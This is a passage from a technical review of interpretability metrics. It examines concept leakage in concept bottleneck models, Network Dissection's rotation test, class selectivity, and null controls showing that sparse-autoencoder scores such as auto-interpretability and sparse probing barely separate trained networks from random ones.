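Hard concepts are binary, so a model can't use the difference between 0.97 and 0.92. Using them often lowers accuracy somewhat, as with the label-free model's 64.8% and the hard one's 62.0%, but it doesn't have to. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes a hard model that also learns which concepts tend to occur together. Its accuracy was 65.5% with true labels and 1.0% with shuffled ones.

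Hard (yes-or-no) concepts can still leak in principle. Seven of them are enough to give each of 100 classes its own code, since $2^7 = 128$, and a network that learns its concepts and its final answer together could use a few concepts that are difficult to check as such a code. Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage through hard concepts, though less than through soft ones.

Other researchers try to measure the leakage. Parisini and colleagues, in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), estimate it from mutual information, as do Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*. The measure that Makonnen and colleagues use is

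$$I(Y;\hat C\mid C) = H(Y\mid C) - H(Y\mid \hat C, C),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. They train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the model's scores. The difference between the two classifiers' average errors (measured as log loss) is the estimated leakage. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage built in, the estimates mostly fell when they should have. Some came out negative, which is impossible for real information, so the method is noisy when data are scarce.

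The measure can also miss leakage. If the bird example includes "large" as a concept alongside "black wings", the two true values together identify the bird. No uncertainty is left for the scores to reduce, so the measure is zero, even though the "black wings" score still leaks a full bit. The same is true of the bird photographs as Koh and colleagues prepared them, because each species has its own fixed profile of attributes. On those labels, the true leakage by this measure is zero for every model, whatever its scores encode.

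Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) avoid most of this problem in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* by testing subsets of the concepts. They start with the concept least correlated with the answer and add the others one at a time. At each step, they compare how well the true labels and the model's scores for those concepts predict the answer. Their leakage score is the average advantage of the model's scores across all the steps, on a scale from 0 to 1.

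They applied it to CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to predict gender from 39 other attributes. A model trained on human concept labels had a leakage score of 0.41. VLG-CBM, which Srivastava and colleagues proposed partly to limit leakage, scored 0.92. On bird photographs VLG-CBM scored only 0.02, so a low score on one dataset doesn't guarantee a low score on another.

Debole and colleagues also show that accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of a model's concepts. On CelebA, three models whose concept labels came from vision-language models predicted gender slightly better than the model trained on human labels (F1 scores of 0.97 to 0.99, against 0.95), but their concepts were much worse. Their concept AUC, the chance that a picture with the concept scores higher than a picture without it, was between 0.32 and 0.41, against 0.75 for the model trained on human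 labels. Guessing should give 0.5, so scores this low are odd, and I would trust the ranking more than the exact numbers.

 

A third remedy is to limit how many concepts the classifier can use. Srivastava and colleagues proposed comparing models at the same *number of effective concepts*, the average number of concepts a model uses to predict each class. *Concept Flow Models* reports that a CIFAR-10 model with 57 effective concepts, all real, was 91.4% accurate. When a penalty on the classifier's weights cut the number to five, accuracy was 85.9%, and with three it was 84.4%. In a separate run with 60 random phrases, a penalty of similar strength lowered accuracy to 37%. The comparison is rough because the two penalties differed slightly and the paper doesn't give the number of effective concepts for the random run, but it suggests that a tight limit reduces accuracy much less with relevant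 concepts than with random ones.

The paper proposes arranging the classes in a tree. The model might first decide between animals and vehicles, then between kinds of animal, using a different small set of concepts at each branch. On CIFAR-10 the tree was 91.6% accurate with about seven effective concepts, and replacing the concepts with random phrases reduced its accuracy to 76.5%. The ordinary model's accuracy fell much less, from 90.9% to 89.2%, so the tree does better on the null control.

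Some of the drop has little to do with meaning, though, because the tree's real concepts were the most predictive ones from a larger pool. In a slightly different configuration on CIFAR-10, a tree scored 81.3% with real concepts picked at random from the pool and 92.3% with the most predictive ones. So about a third of the gain over random phrases came from using relevant concepts, and the rest from selecting them for accuracy. On the bird dataset, relevance accounted for a little over half of the gain.

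A short list of concepts can also contain the wrong names. The tree recognised a weightlifter doing a clean and jerk, and one of the concepts it used was "child-sized cleaning tool".

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy and colleagues ran studies with human participants and concluded that explanations become much less useful in practice beyond about 32 concepts. The ordinary models in the table of random phrases used more than 340 effective concepts for birds and for TinyImageNet, while the tree used 109 and 92 respectively. Only the tree's seven concepts for CIFAR-10 are within the limit. That figure is an average per class, so a reader who wants to know why the model chose "cat" over the nine alternatives may have to look at many more.

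### When leakage is harmless to the user

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do harm, but argues that researchers shouldn't try to remove all of it, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles unless information about scales reaches the classifier another way. On this account, leakage is *benign* if the extra information makes up for what the concepts leave out and is separate from the part of the representation that a user changes when correcting a concept. To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that penalises wrong answers given when every concept is set to its true value.

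The main example is a bird classifier with only 22 of the usual 112 attributes. A model restricted to those 22 concepts was 47.6% accurate, while a hybrid model that also had 500 unnamed numbers was 73.3% accurate. The two models' concept scores were about equally good, and correcting the hybrid's concepts improved its answers.

Correcting a model's concepts can sharply lower its accuracy when the leaked information is inside the concept scores themselves. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring What Matters* with pictures of cartoon robots, which a known rule about body parts divides into two types. When a concept model had learned from correct labels for the parts in the rule, correcting its uncertain concepts raised its accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. Correcting the concepts of a label-free model, which had learned from labels supplied by CLIP, cut its accuracy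 from 71.9% to 53.6%, close to chance.

CLIP's labels were often wrong, so the classifier might have adapted to those mistakes. To test this, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each of the model's scores to yes or no. This left the model's yes-or-no predictions unchanged, but accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the classifier must have relied on something that rounding removes. Some of that may be real uncertainty, such as a score of 0.55 for a knee that is barely visible, but Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the models relied on leakage.

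The hybrid avoids this because it keeps its extra information in separate numbers, which don't change when a user corrects a concept. This kind of leakage seems harmless if the user only wants corrections to improve the model's answers.

If legibility means what people can predict, locate or describe, there is good reason to expect the hybrid to be less legible than the restricted model to a user who wants to know why it gave an answer. The restricted model's answer depends only on its 22 scores, so anyone with the scores and the weights could work it out, whether or not the answer was right. The hybrid can give different answers for two birds with identical concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the hybrid is no less interpretable by the usual measures, and that claims to the contrary can't be tested unless someone says what interpretability means. That complaint is fair, but defining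 legibility this way makes the claim testable.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with incomplete concepts, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions. This confuses explaining a prediction with predicting correctly. The restricted model's concept scores do determine its prediction, and it is a shortfall in performance that they often don't determine the correct species.

The hybrid's weights are the best evidence on the other side. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the hybrid and in the restricted model. On average 4.3 of the five matched, almost as many as the 4.5 for two restricted models trained from different random starting points. This suggests that the hybrid uses its named concepts in much the same way as the restricted model. The comparison doesn't show how much the 500 unnamed numbers contribute together, and many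 small contributions can outweigh five large ones. The hybrid was right on at least a quarter of the test pictures where the restricted model was wrong, so the unnamed numbers probably have a considerable effect.

The unnamed numbers could also hide a shortcut. Suppose a hybrid model graded knee x-rays partly by a marker that one hospital prints on its films. A radiologist could correct the bone-spur score and get a better grade, but would not find the marker among the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga regards shortcuts as a legitimate concern but sets them aside as a problem for neural networks in general. Since the hybrid's final classifier is linear, its developers could at least show the radiologist how much of each grade came from the unnamed numbers.

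## Experiments that hold accuracy fixed and change the units

Concept models can stay accurate even when their concepts lose all meaning. Ordinary networks have no named concepts, but researchers can change their units instead. *Network Dissection*, which scores a network by how many labelled concepts its units match, does this by rotating the representation.

### Matching units to labelled regions

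*Network Dissection* studies convolutional networks, in which each unit produces a map of its activity across the picture instead of a single number. The method compares these maps with the labelled regions of pictures in Broden, a collection whose labels cover nearly 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes.

For each unit, the method finds the level that its activity exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the collection. It enlarges the map to the size of the picture and marks the region above that level. If $M$ is the set of marked pixels in all the pictures and $L$ is the set of pixels labelled with some concept, the match between them is the *intersection over union*:

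$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 800, and 300 pixels are in both sets, the IoU is $300/1500 = 0.2$. Each unit gets the label with the highest IoU, if that IoU is above 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different labels its units receive, so ten units labeled "lamp" count once.

The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If the two regions are equally large, a unit can pass when only 8% of the pixels it marks fall on the concept. *Network Dissection* reports that other cut-offs change the counts but not the ranking of networks.

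### Rotating the representation

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that random combinations of units were as interpretable as single units. If that were true, mixing a layer's units together should barely change the number of different concepts they match. *Network Dissection* tested this on AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise 205 kinds of place. Multiplying the outputs of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer by a random rotation matrix produced 256 mixed units, which matched 80% fewer different concepts than the originals. With partial rotations, the number fell as the rotation increased.

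A case with two units shows why a linear classifier is unaffected. Suppose $h_1$ responds to lamps and $h_2$ to beds, and the classifier's total for "bedroom" is $h_1 + 3h_2$. A rotation of about 37 degrees gives the new units

$$r_1 = 0.8h_1 - 0.6h_2, \qquad r_2 = 0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2.$$

A picture with only a lamp might have the old values $(10, 0)$, which become $(8, 6)$. A picture with only a bed might have $(0, 10)$, which becomes $(-6, 8)$. The unit $r_2$ is now active for both lamps and beds, so it's harder to name. But a classifier that gives the new units weights of $-1$ and $3$ computes

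$$-r_1 + 3r_2 = h_1 + 3h_2,$$

which is the original total for every possible picture. Rotation also preserves the distances between pictures, so the classes lie exactly as far apart as before. The later layers of AlexNet aren't linear, but they can still produce identical outputs if the network first undoes the rotation.

The number of labels therefore does not measure classifiability. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) found a similar contrast in Inception-v3, a more accurate network. Its representation matched 50 different concepts along principal components and 208 along directions the paper's method learned. In factor analysis, every rotation of the factors fits the data equally well, so statisticians have long chosen one that is easy to interpret. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) uses one of their methods, Varimax, to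 find axes in CLIP's representations that line up with concepts.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) attributes the alignment between concepts and single units in trained networks to the activation function, a simple operation that a network usually applies to each unit separately, such as setting negative values to zero. When the activation function favoured other directions, the representations clustered around those directions instead.

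The AlexNet result may not hold for transformers. In a transformer, each layer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found that the residual streams of separately trained transformers differ by what looks like a random rotation. A sparse autoencoder trained on one network failed on another, but a single rotation restored most of its reconstruction accuracy. If the positions in a residual stream are this arbitrary, rotating the stream again should hardly change how many concepts they match.

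### Applying the test to other scores

The rotation experiment suggests a general test: a score that no accuracy-preserving change can move may be measuring only separability.

Reordering the units also preserves accuracy, but a person can read them equally well in any order. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) therefore argues that a score should stay the same when units are reordered and fall when they are mixed.

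Rotation has no effect on the Inherent Interpretability Score when the concepts are image patches. Each concept vector is an average of representations, so rotating the representations also rotates the concept vectors, from $C$ to $QC$. The concept scores become

$$(QC)^\top Qx = C^\top Q^\top Qx = C^\top x,$$

exactly as before. This alone isn't a defect, because the reader of such an explanation sees the concept scores and not the units. Shuffling the concept names, which the score also ignores, is a fairer test because it ruins the explanation for the reader.

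For sparse autoencoders, the result depends on how many latents a test uses. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, point out that a linear classifier using all the latents is unaffected by rotation, while *sparse probing*, which predicts a labelled attribute from one or a few latents, can get much worse. They trained the small language model Pythia-160M for five rounds on its own output, trained a control on real text, and adapted an autoencoder to each. With all the latents, a classifier did about as well on both models. With only the best one, two or five, it did worse on the model trained on its own output. The information was still there but had spread over more latents. (A larger model, Gemma-2-2B, showed no consistent loss of this kind.)

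Sparse probing still measures a classifier's accuracy. A score that falls under rotation doesn't necessarily measure human understanding, since rotation also changes unrelated quantities such as the average value of a network's first unit.

### What a matching label leaves out

*Network Dissection* checked its labels with people. Raters saw 15 pictures for each AlexNet unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, people could interpret 194 of the 256 units. The automatic labels described 71% of these units, against 91% for labels that people had written. In the first layer, the automatic labels described 37% of the interpretable units, against 82% for the human labels, partly because Broden has few words for simple patterns. The automatic count of interpretable units therefore misses some that people understand.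 The raters judged only the original units, so the experiment doesn't show how many rotated units they would have understood.

A label can also depend on the pictures used to find it. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tried different numbers of pictures with CLIP-Dissect, a newer method that labels neurons using CLIP. One neuron's label switched between "python", "sculpture" and "reptiles".

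A single label is often too crude to describe what a unit responds to. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) search for formulas that join concepts with "and", "or" and "not". One unit in a place classifier had the label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula raised this to 0.17 and showed that the unit responds to sports fields in general. Across the layer, formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099.

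Longer formulas fit better partly because they can list more exceptions. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, note that the best possible IoU would approach 1 if length were unlimited. A formula with hundreds of terms could then get a nearly perfect score and still be useless to a reader.

Formulas with the same IoU can also give readers different impressions of a unit. La Rosa and Gilpin found the formula "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The data contain no ball pits in dining rooms, so "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit" fits equally well without suggesting this.

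### Unit matching and accuracy

A score that drops when the units are rotated can still rise with accuracy. IoU measures how accurately a unit detects a concept, and Broden's concepts include 468 kinds of scene. If a place classifier gets better at recognising kitchens, one of its units may match "kitchen" more closely, even if people find that unit no easier to understand.

*Network Dissection* found that networks with more object-matching units tended to be more accurate when reused to recognise human actions. But the networks formed two clusters, with those trained on human labels doing better on both measures than those trained without them, so the kind of training could have caused both results. Within one design, AlexNet, the two measures sometimes moved in opposite directions. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values during training, raised accuracy from 50.0%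 to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of matched concepts. Tripling the width of the last convolutional layer and simplifying the layers after it lowered accuracy by half a point but produced many more matches.

Mu and Andreas compared units within a single network. For each unit, they measured the whole network's accuracy on the inputs that activated it. In the place classifier, accuracy tended to be higher for units with a higher IoU ($r = 0.31$). In a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, the correlation was negative ($r = -0.60$). Many of the best-explained language units followed shallow rules. One favoured "contradiction" when the word "man" appeared only in the first sentence, a rule that is easy to understand but often wrong.

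The language result is a good counterexample to the idea that interpretable units always go with accurate predictions. Neither correlation shows whether more accurate *networks* are easier to understand, since each comes from one network. In the image result, IoU accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy, and the correlation might arise because clear pictures of familiar objects are easy both to classify and to match with labels. Mu and Andreas say the relation depends on the concepts in the search. Their language concepts were mostly single words and parts of speech, which can describe shallow rules but not much reasoning.

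### Selective units

Other scores use the network's own classes instead of a separate list of concepts. The *class selectivity index* of a unit is

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the other classes. For units that are never negative, the index runs from 0, when every class gets the same response, to 1, when only one class gets any response.

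This is a rough measure of class separability for a single unit. The unit that averaged 2 on cats and 5 on dogs has an index of $3/7 = 0.43$. The numerator is the gap between class averages, as in Fisher's ratio, but the index ignores the spread within each class, so it would stay at 0.43 even if the variances shrank and the unit's accuracy rose from 77% to 93%. Like Fisher's ratio, it doesn't depend on what the unit responds to.

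Some researchers still treat selectivity as interpretability. In *Olfactory-Inspired Sparse Combinatorial Coding for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition*, Deshpande (2026) studies networks that find the names of people, places and organisations in text. To "directly quantify the interpretability" of a unit, Deshpande subtracts its lowest average response to a class from its highest, then divides by the highest. A unit that responded equally to people and places but never to organisations would get a perfect score.

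Comparing averages also works badly for rare concepts. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures of how well a label fits a unit by randomly deleting half of the correct labels, or adding an equal number of wrong ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pictures contain a lamp, and a unit outputs 1 for those and 0 for the rest. Deleting five lamp labels lowers the difference in average activity between labelled and unlabelled pictures only from 1 to 0.995, but it halves the IoU. IoU passed both tests, while the difference in averages failed the deletion test. Oikarinen and colleagues consider passing the tests necessary but not sufficient for a reliable measure.

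Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether accurate networks need selective units at all. They trained networks to minimise

$$\text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity},$$

so a negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive one rewards it. On Tiny ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-18 had an average selectivity of 0.35 and was 51.6% accurate. Reducing selectivity to 0.22 *raised* accuracy to 53.6%, and at 0.12 the network was still about as accurate as the original. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength they tried, eventually to about 25%.

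Training might have moved the selectivity from single units into combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations. Selectivity had fallen in these combinations too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed.

A network can therefore separate classes well without having selective units. If selectivity were used as an interpretability score, the most accurate of these ResNet-18s would rank below the original. That ranking may be right, but the experiments had no human participants, so they can't show whether the less selective networks were harder to understand.

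Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) revised part of this result in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. They trained the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet and suppressed selectivity in all but its last group of layers. Suppression from the start harmed accuracy, but suppression that began after the first pass through the data had little effect. Selective units seem to help a network start learning, and many of those that remain after training are remnants of that phase. A network suppressed late and one never suppressed have similar accuracy but different units. Such pairs are rare, and researchers could show their units to people.

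Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that interpretability claims such as "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function are too vague for any result to refute. They prefer predictions that an experiment could refute. If single units matter, for example, removing units selective for curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, and removing more selective units should reduce it further. If combinations of units matter more, removing a combination that represents curves should cause a larger drop. They also urge researchers to verify with controlled experiments that methods meant to inform people actually do so.

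*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that methods that intervene on a network's parts come closer to this standard, but often lack a stable unit to intervene on and clear criteria for failure. Interpretability scores could meet the standard more easily than these methods. Before computing a score, its inventors could name a change that should lower the score while keeping accuracy the same, and predict which tasks people would do worse after that change.

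## Sparse autoencoder scores on random networks and frozen weights

As null controls, researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, or frozen parts of the autoencoder at random values, and then computed the usual scores. Some of the scores barely changed. Two of the most common scores, auto-interpretability and sparse probing, are classification accuracies.

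### What the auto-interpretability score measures

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually have language models interpret them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical method. For each latent, a language model is given up to 15 of the texts that activate it most strongly and writes a short description of what they share. A second language model gets the description and 100 texts, 50 that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't, and guesses which texts activate it. The *auto-interpretability score* is the share of correct guesses, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

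If the second model accepts a share $a$ of the activating texts and rejects a share $r$ of the others, the score is

$$\frac{a + r}{2}.$$

The value of $r$ depends heavily on which non-activating texts the researchers choose. Suppose a latent responds only to rental contracts, but its description is "legal language", and the second model accepts 90% of all legal texts. If the non-activating texts are random and 2% of them are legal, the model wrongly accepts about 2% of them, and the score is 0.94. If they are all legal texts about something else, it wrongly accepts 90% of them, and the score is 0.5, although the latent and the description haven't changed. The score measures how well a description separates two sets of texts, so a description that is too broad can still score well if the sets are different enough.

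Delisle and Tan (2026) measured this effect in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* using AUROC, the chance that the second model rates an activating text above a non-activating one. For randomly chosen latents in Gemma-2-9B, AUROC was 0.833 against random texts and 0.675 against texts that activate a similar latent. AUROC also depended on which language model wrote the descriptions and which judged them. For the most influential latents in GPT-2, it was 0.470 when Qwen wrote and Mistral judged, and 0.665 when they swapped roles.

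A description can also get a high score and still be too broad in another way. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) has a language model write new texts to fit what a latent seems to respond to, then checks whether those texts activate the latent. Eight latents with scores above 0.9 responded to none of the new texts, though for three of them this may be because the texts put the relevant words right at the start. Conversely, some latents with scores of 0.6 or less responded reliably to new texts and looked easy to interpret.

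*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) scores latents without using descriptions. A language model sees five texts and picks the one that doesn't activate the latent. The odd text activates some other latent, which rules out some very dull texts, but the score is still an accuracy and depends on how much the odd text differs from the other four.

Sparse probing is more explicitly a classification test. Researchers take texts with a known label, such as the author's profession, find the latents whose average activity differs most between the labelled groups, and train a linear classifier on the top one or few. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new texts, so it measures the classifiability of a representation using a limited number of units. The limit matters because a concept captured by one latent is probably easier to find than one spread over hundreds, but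 the score can be high without anyone recognising the concept in the latent.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family, choosing models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three random versions:

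- the weights that each model had before its training began;
- new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- new random weights everywhere except in the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token (a word or piece of a word).

They also ran a stricter control that kept the trained model but replaced the embeddings with fresh random numbers every time a token occurred, so "papers" never had the same embedding twice.

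The main score is fuzzing, a variant in which the second language model is given texts with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the marks are in the right places. On the largest model tested, the trained and random versions scored nearly the same, while the control was close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in smaller models. The scores were also insensitive to the autoencoder's quality. On Pythia-1B, a tiny autoencoder that reconstructed the representation badly scored about as well as the standard one.

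A network with random weights is very bad at predicting text, so the score can't have been following the network's performance here. It followed structure in the text that random weights leave intact. Suppose a token's representation is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of things that are true of the token and $D$ holds a direction for each. If a random layer multiplies this by a matrix $W$, the result is

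$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions have changed but the sparse list is the same, so an autoencoder may be able to find it again. Real layers aren't purely linear, but Heap and colleagues show with small artificial networks that random layers can preserve this sparse structure and perhaps increase it. They don't establish whether preserving or increasing it matters more in Pythia.

A high score can be correct even for a latent in a random network. In one untrained model, a latent responded to the word "papers" in texts about abrasives, homework and vehicle documents. Anyone could learn to predict when it will activate, so it is legible by the definition used so far. A high score for it would not be evidence that the network has learned anything. The random network is a good null control for claims about learned computation, but a poor one for the legibility of single latents, because the text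 going into it still has meaning. The score does fall on the control that also scrambles the text.

The descriptions themselves can be poor. A latent in a random model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the language model described it as responding to nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. A person shown the three texts would probably describe the latent more accurately.

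Trained and random networks do differ in how many tokens a latent responds to. Heap and colleagues measure this with entropy,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token $t$. In bits, a latent that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models entropy rose from layer to layer, while in the random ones it mostly stayed low. High entropy isn't a sign of legibility by itself, since the scrambled control had the highest entropy and the worst scores. The telling group is latents with high entropy *and* a high score, which respond to many different words that one description covers. Heap and colleagues found these only in the trained network. An average over all latents hides them.

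Earlier results were more favourable to the scores. Heap and colleagues cite work by Bricken and colleagues in which auto-interpretability clearly separated trained from random one-layer models, which fits the wider gap that Heap and colleagues found in small models. They also cite a study of chess games in which autoencoders found much more structure in trained networks. They suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare in the input or match single tokens.

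A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarises replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others, who consider the results valid but attribute them partly to the auto-interpretability pipeline used for scoring. Heap and colleagues similarly conclude that their result reveals a limitation of the evaluation methods, and that autoencoders on trained models may well find meaningful features.

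One proposed remedy is to check whether a latent reappears when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) repeated the comparison on GPT-2 and found that the random network's latents had high auto-interpretability scores but did not recur between runs. In trained networks, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that latents shared by more runs scored higher on average, but many latents that appeared in only one run also scored well. Recurrence can't replace a test of legibility, because a latent could recur in every run without anyone being able to name it.

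### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. They trained three versions. One fixes the decoder vectors at random values, and another does the same with the encoder vectors. The third, near-frozen version trains the decoder vectors but keeps each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

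They report that these baselines match full training: 0.87 against 0.90 on auto-interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. No single baseline achieved all three results. The figures for auto-interpretability and editing come from the near-frozen version, and the figure for probing comes from the frozen decoder. For one common type of autoencoder on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the full results were:

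| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Near-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the representation that the autoencoder reproduces.

The near-frozen version is not fully random, because training still has a lot of room to move its latents towards features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given feature lying within the allowed range of even one starting vector is below $10^{-315}$, so no latent can point exactly at a feature. But in a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random starting vector is almost at right angles to any particular feature, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have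 a cosine of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Training can therefore raise a latent's cosine to a feature from about 0.02 to about 0.6. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68, but even that limit allows a cosine of about 0.3.

Freezing the decoder completely is a cleaner intervention, but the probing and auto-interpretability scores don't use the decoder. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, showed this by shuffling the decoder vectors of a trained autoencoder, so that each latent added another latent's direction. Both scores stayed the same within the noise. With a frozen decoder, the encoder still learns from data, so the good probing score is not so surprising.

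The frozen encoder is the fairer control for these two scores, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents had auto-interpretability scores above 0.7, while the fully trained version's average score was 0.90. Its probing score was 0.64, well above chance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by accident.

A rough calculation shows that choosing the best of many random latents can produce a respectable score. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to the direction that best separates two classes has a cosine of about 0.09 with it. If the representation varies equally in all directions within each class, Fisher's ratio along the closest random direction is $0.09^2$ times the ratio along the best direction. A ratio of 32, which gives nearly perfect accuracy, would fall to 0.26, which gives 64% accuracy.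 The close match with the measured score is luck, since real representations vary much more in some directions than in others.

The causal editing score tests whether swapping latents can change one fact and leave others alone, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while still expecting Parisians to speak French. It averages success at changing the target with success at preserving the rest, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. On the language model Llama-3-8B, one frozen version reproduced none of the variance and scored exactly at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for full training. The frozen decoder's 0.55 on Gemma is therefore only about 0.05 above the score for doing nothing, while the trained version's 0.72 is about 0.22 above it.

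"Match" also overstates how well the baselines did in the repeated runs. With three random starts for each version, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training improves these scores, but some by surprisingly little. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone proposing a new autoencoder report its scores alongside those of the three baselines.

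### When the true features are known

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial representations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, in a space of 100 dimensions. They then checked how many of the features four types of autoencoder recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, each autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%.

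These autoencoders reconstructed so much with so few features because they found the common ones. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an autoencoder can do well on reconstruction while missing almost all the rare ones.

The result depends on the set-up. When all the features in the artificial data were equally common, the same three types recovered almost none of them, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. That success didn't carry over to Gemma, where TopK's frozen versions were as competitive as those of the other types. Real networks may also have fewer features per dimension, or features that occur together, which would change how hard the features are to find.

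### Auditing the scores

Chanin tested six scores from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. Chanin checked whether each score stays the same when someone repeats the test, improves as the autoencoder trains, and agrees with the truth on artificial data.

Two of the scores did badly. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a classifier that has learned to use the wrong cue, such as gender when predicting profession, and measures how much of the bias disappears after researchers delete the latents most associated with that cue. Targeted Probe Perturbation deletes the latents for one profession and checks whether only that profession's classifier gets worse. When the tests deleted 500 latents, both scores fell as the autoencoders trained. On artificial data, Spurious Correlation Removal with the usual ten deletions ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the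 true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 deletions, the score correlated negatively with the recovery of true features ($\rho = -0.64$).

The most reliable score was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that uses 113 classification tasks instead of five. Repeating the test changed its result by only about 0.2%. It separated different types of autoencoder well but variants of the same type poorly.

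Auto-interpretability scores were fairly repeatable when Chanin averaged over 1,000 latents. By Chanin's rule of thumb, a difference of more than 0.016 between two autoencoders is unlikely to be noise at that sample size. With the 200 latents Korznikov and colleagues used, the threshold rises to roughly 0.04. Their gap of 0.03 between the near-frozen and fully trained versions comes from a single run, so it could be noise in either direction.

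Chanin also scored an autoencoder with random weights, adjusted so that the usual number of latents were active:

| Score | Trained | Decoder shuffled | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

All four scores distinguish the trained autoencoder from the random one, so they carry some information. But on the first three, the random autoencoder's advantage over guessing is 64% to 69% of the trained one's. Without the comparison, a reader could easily mistake the random autoencoder's score of 0.745 for that of a weak but working one.

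### A reliable score of something else

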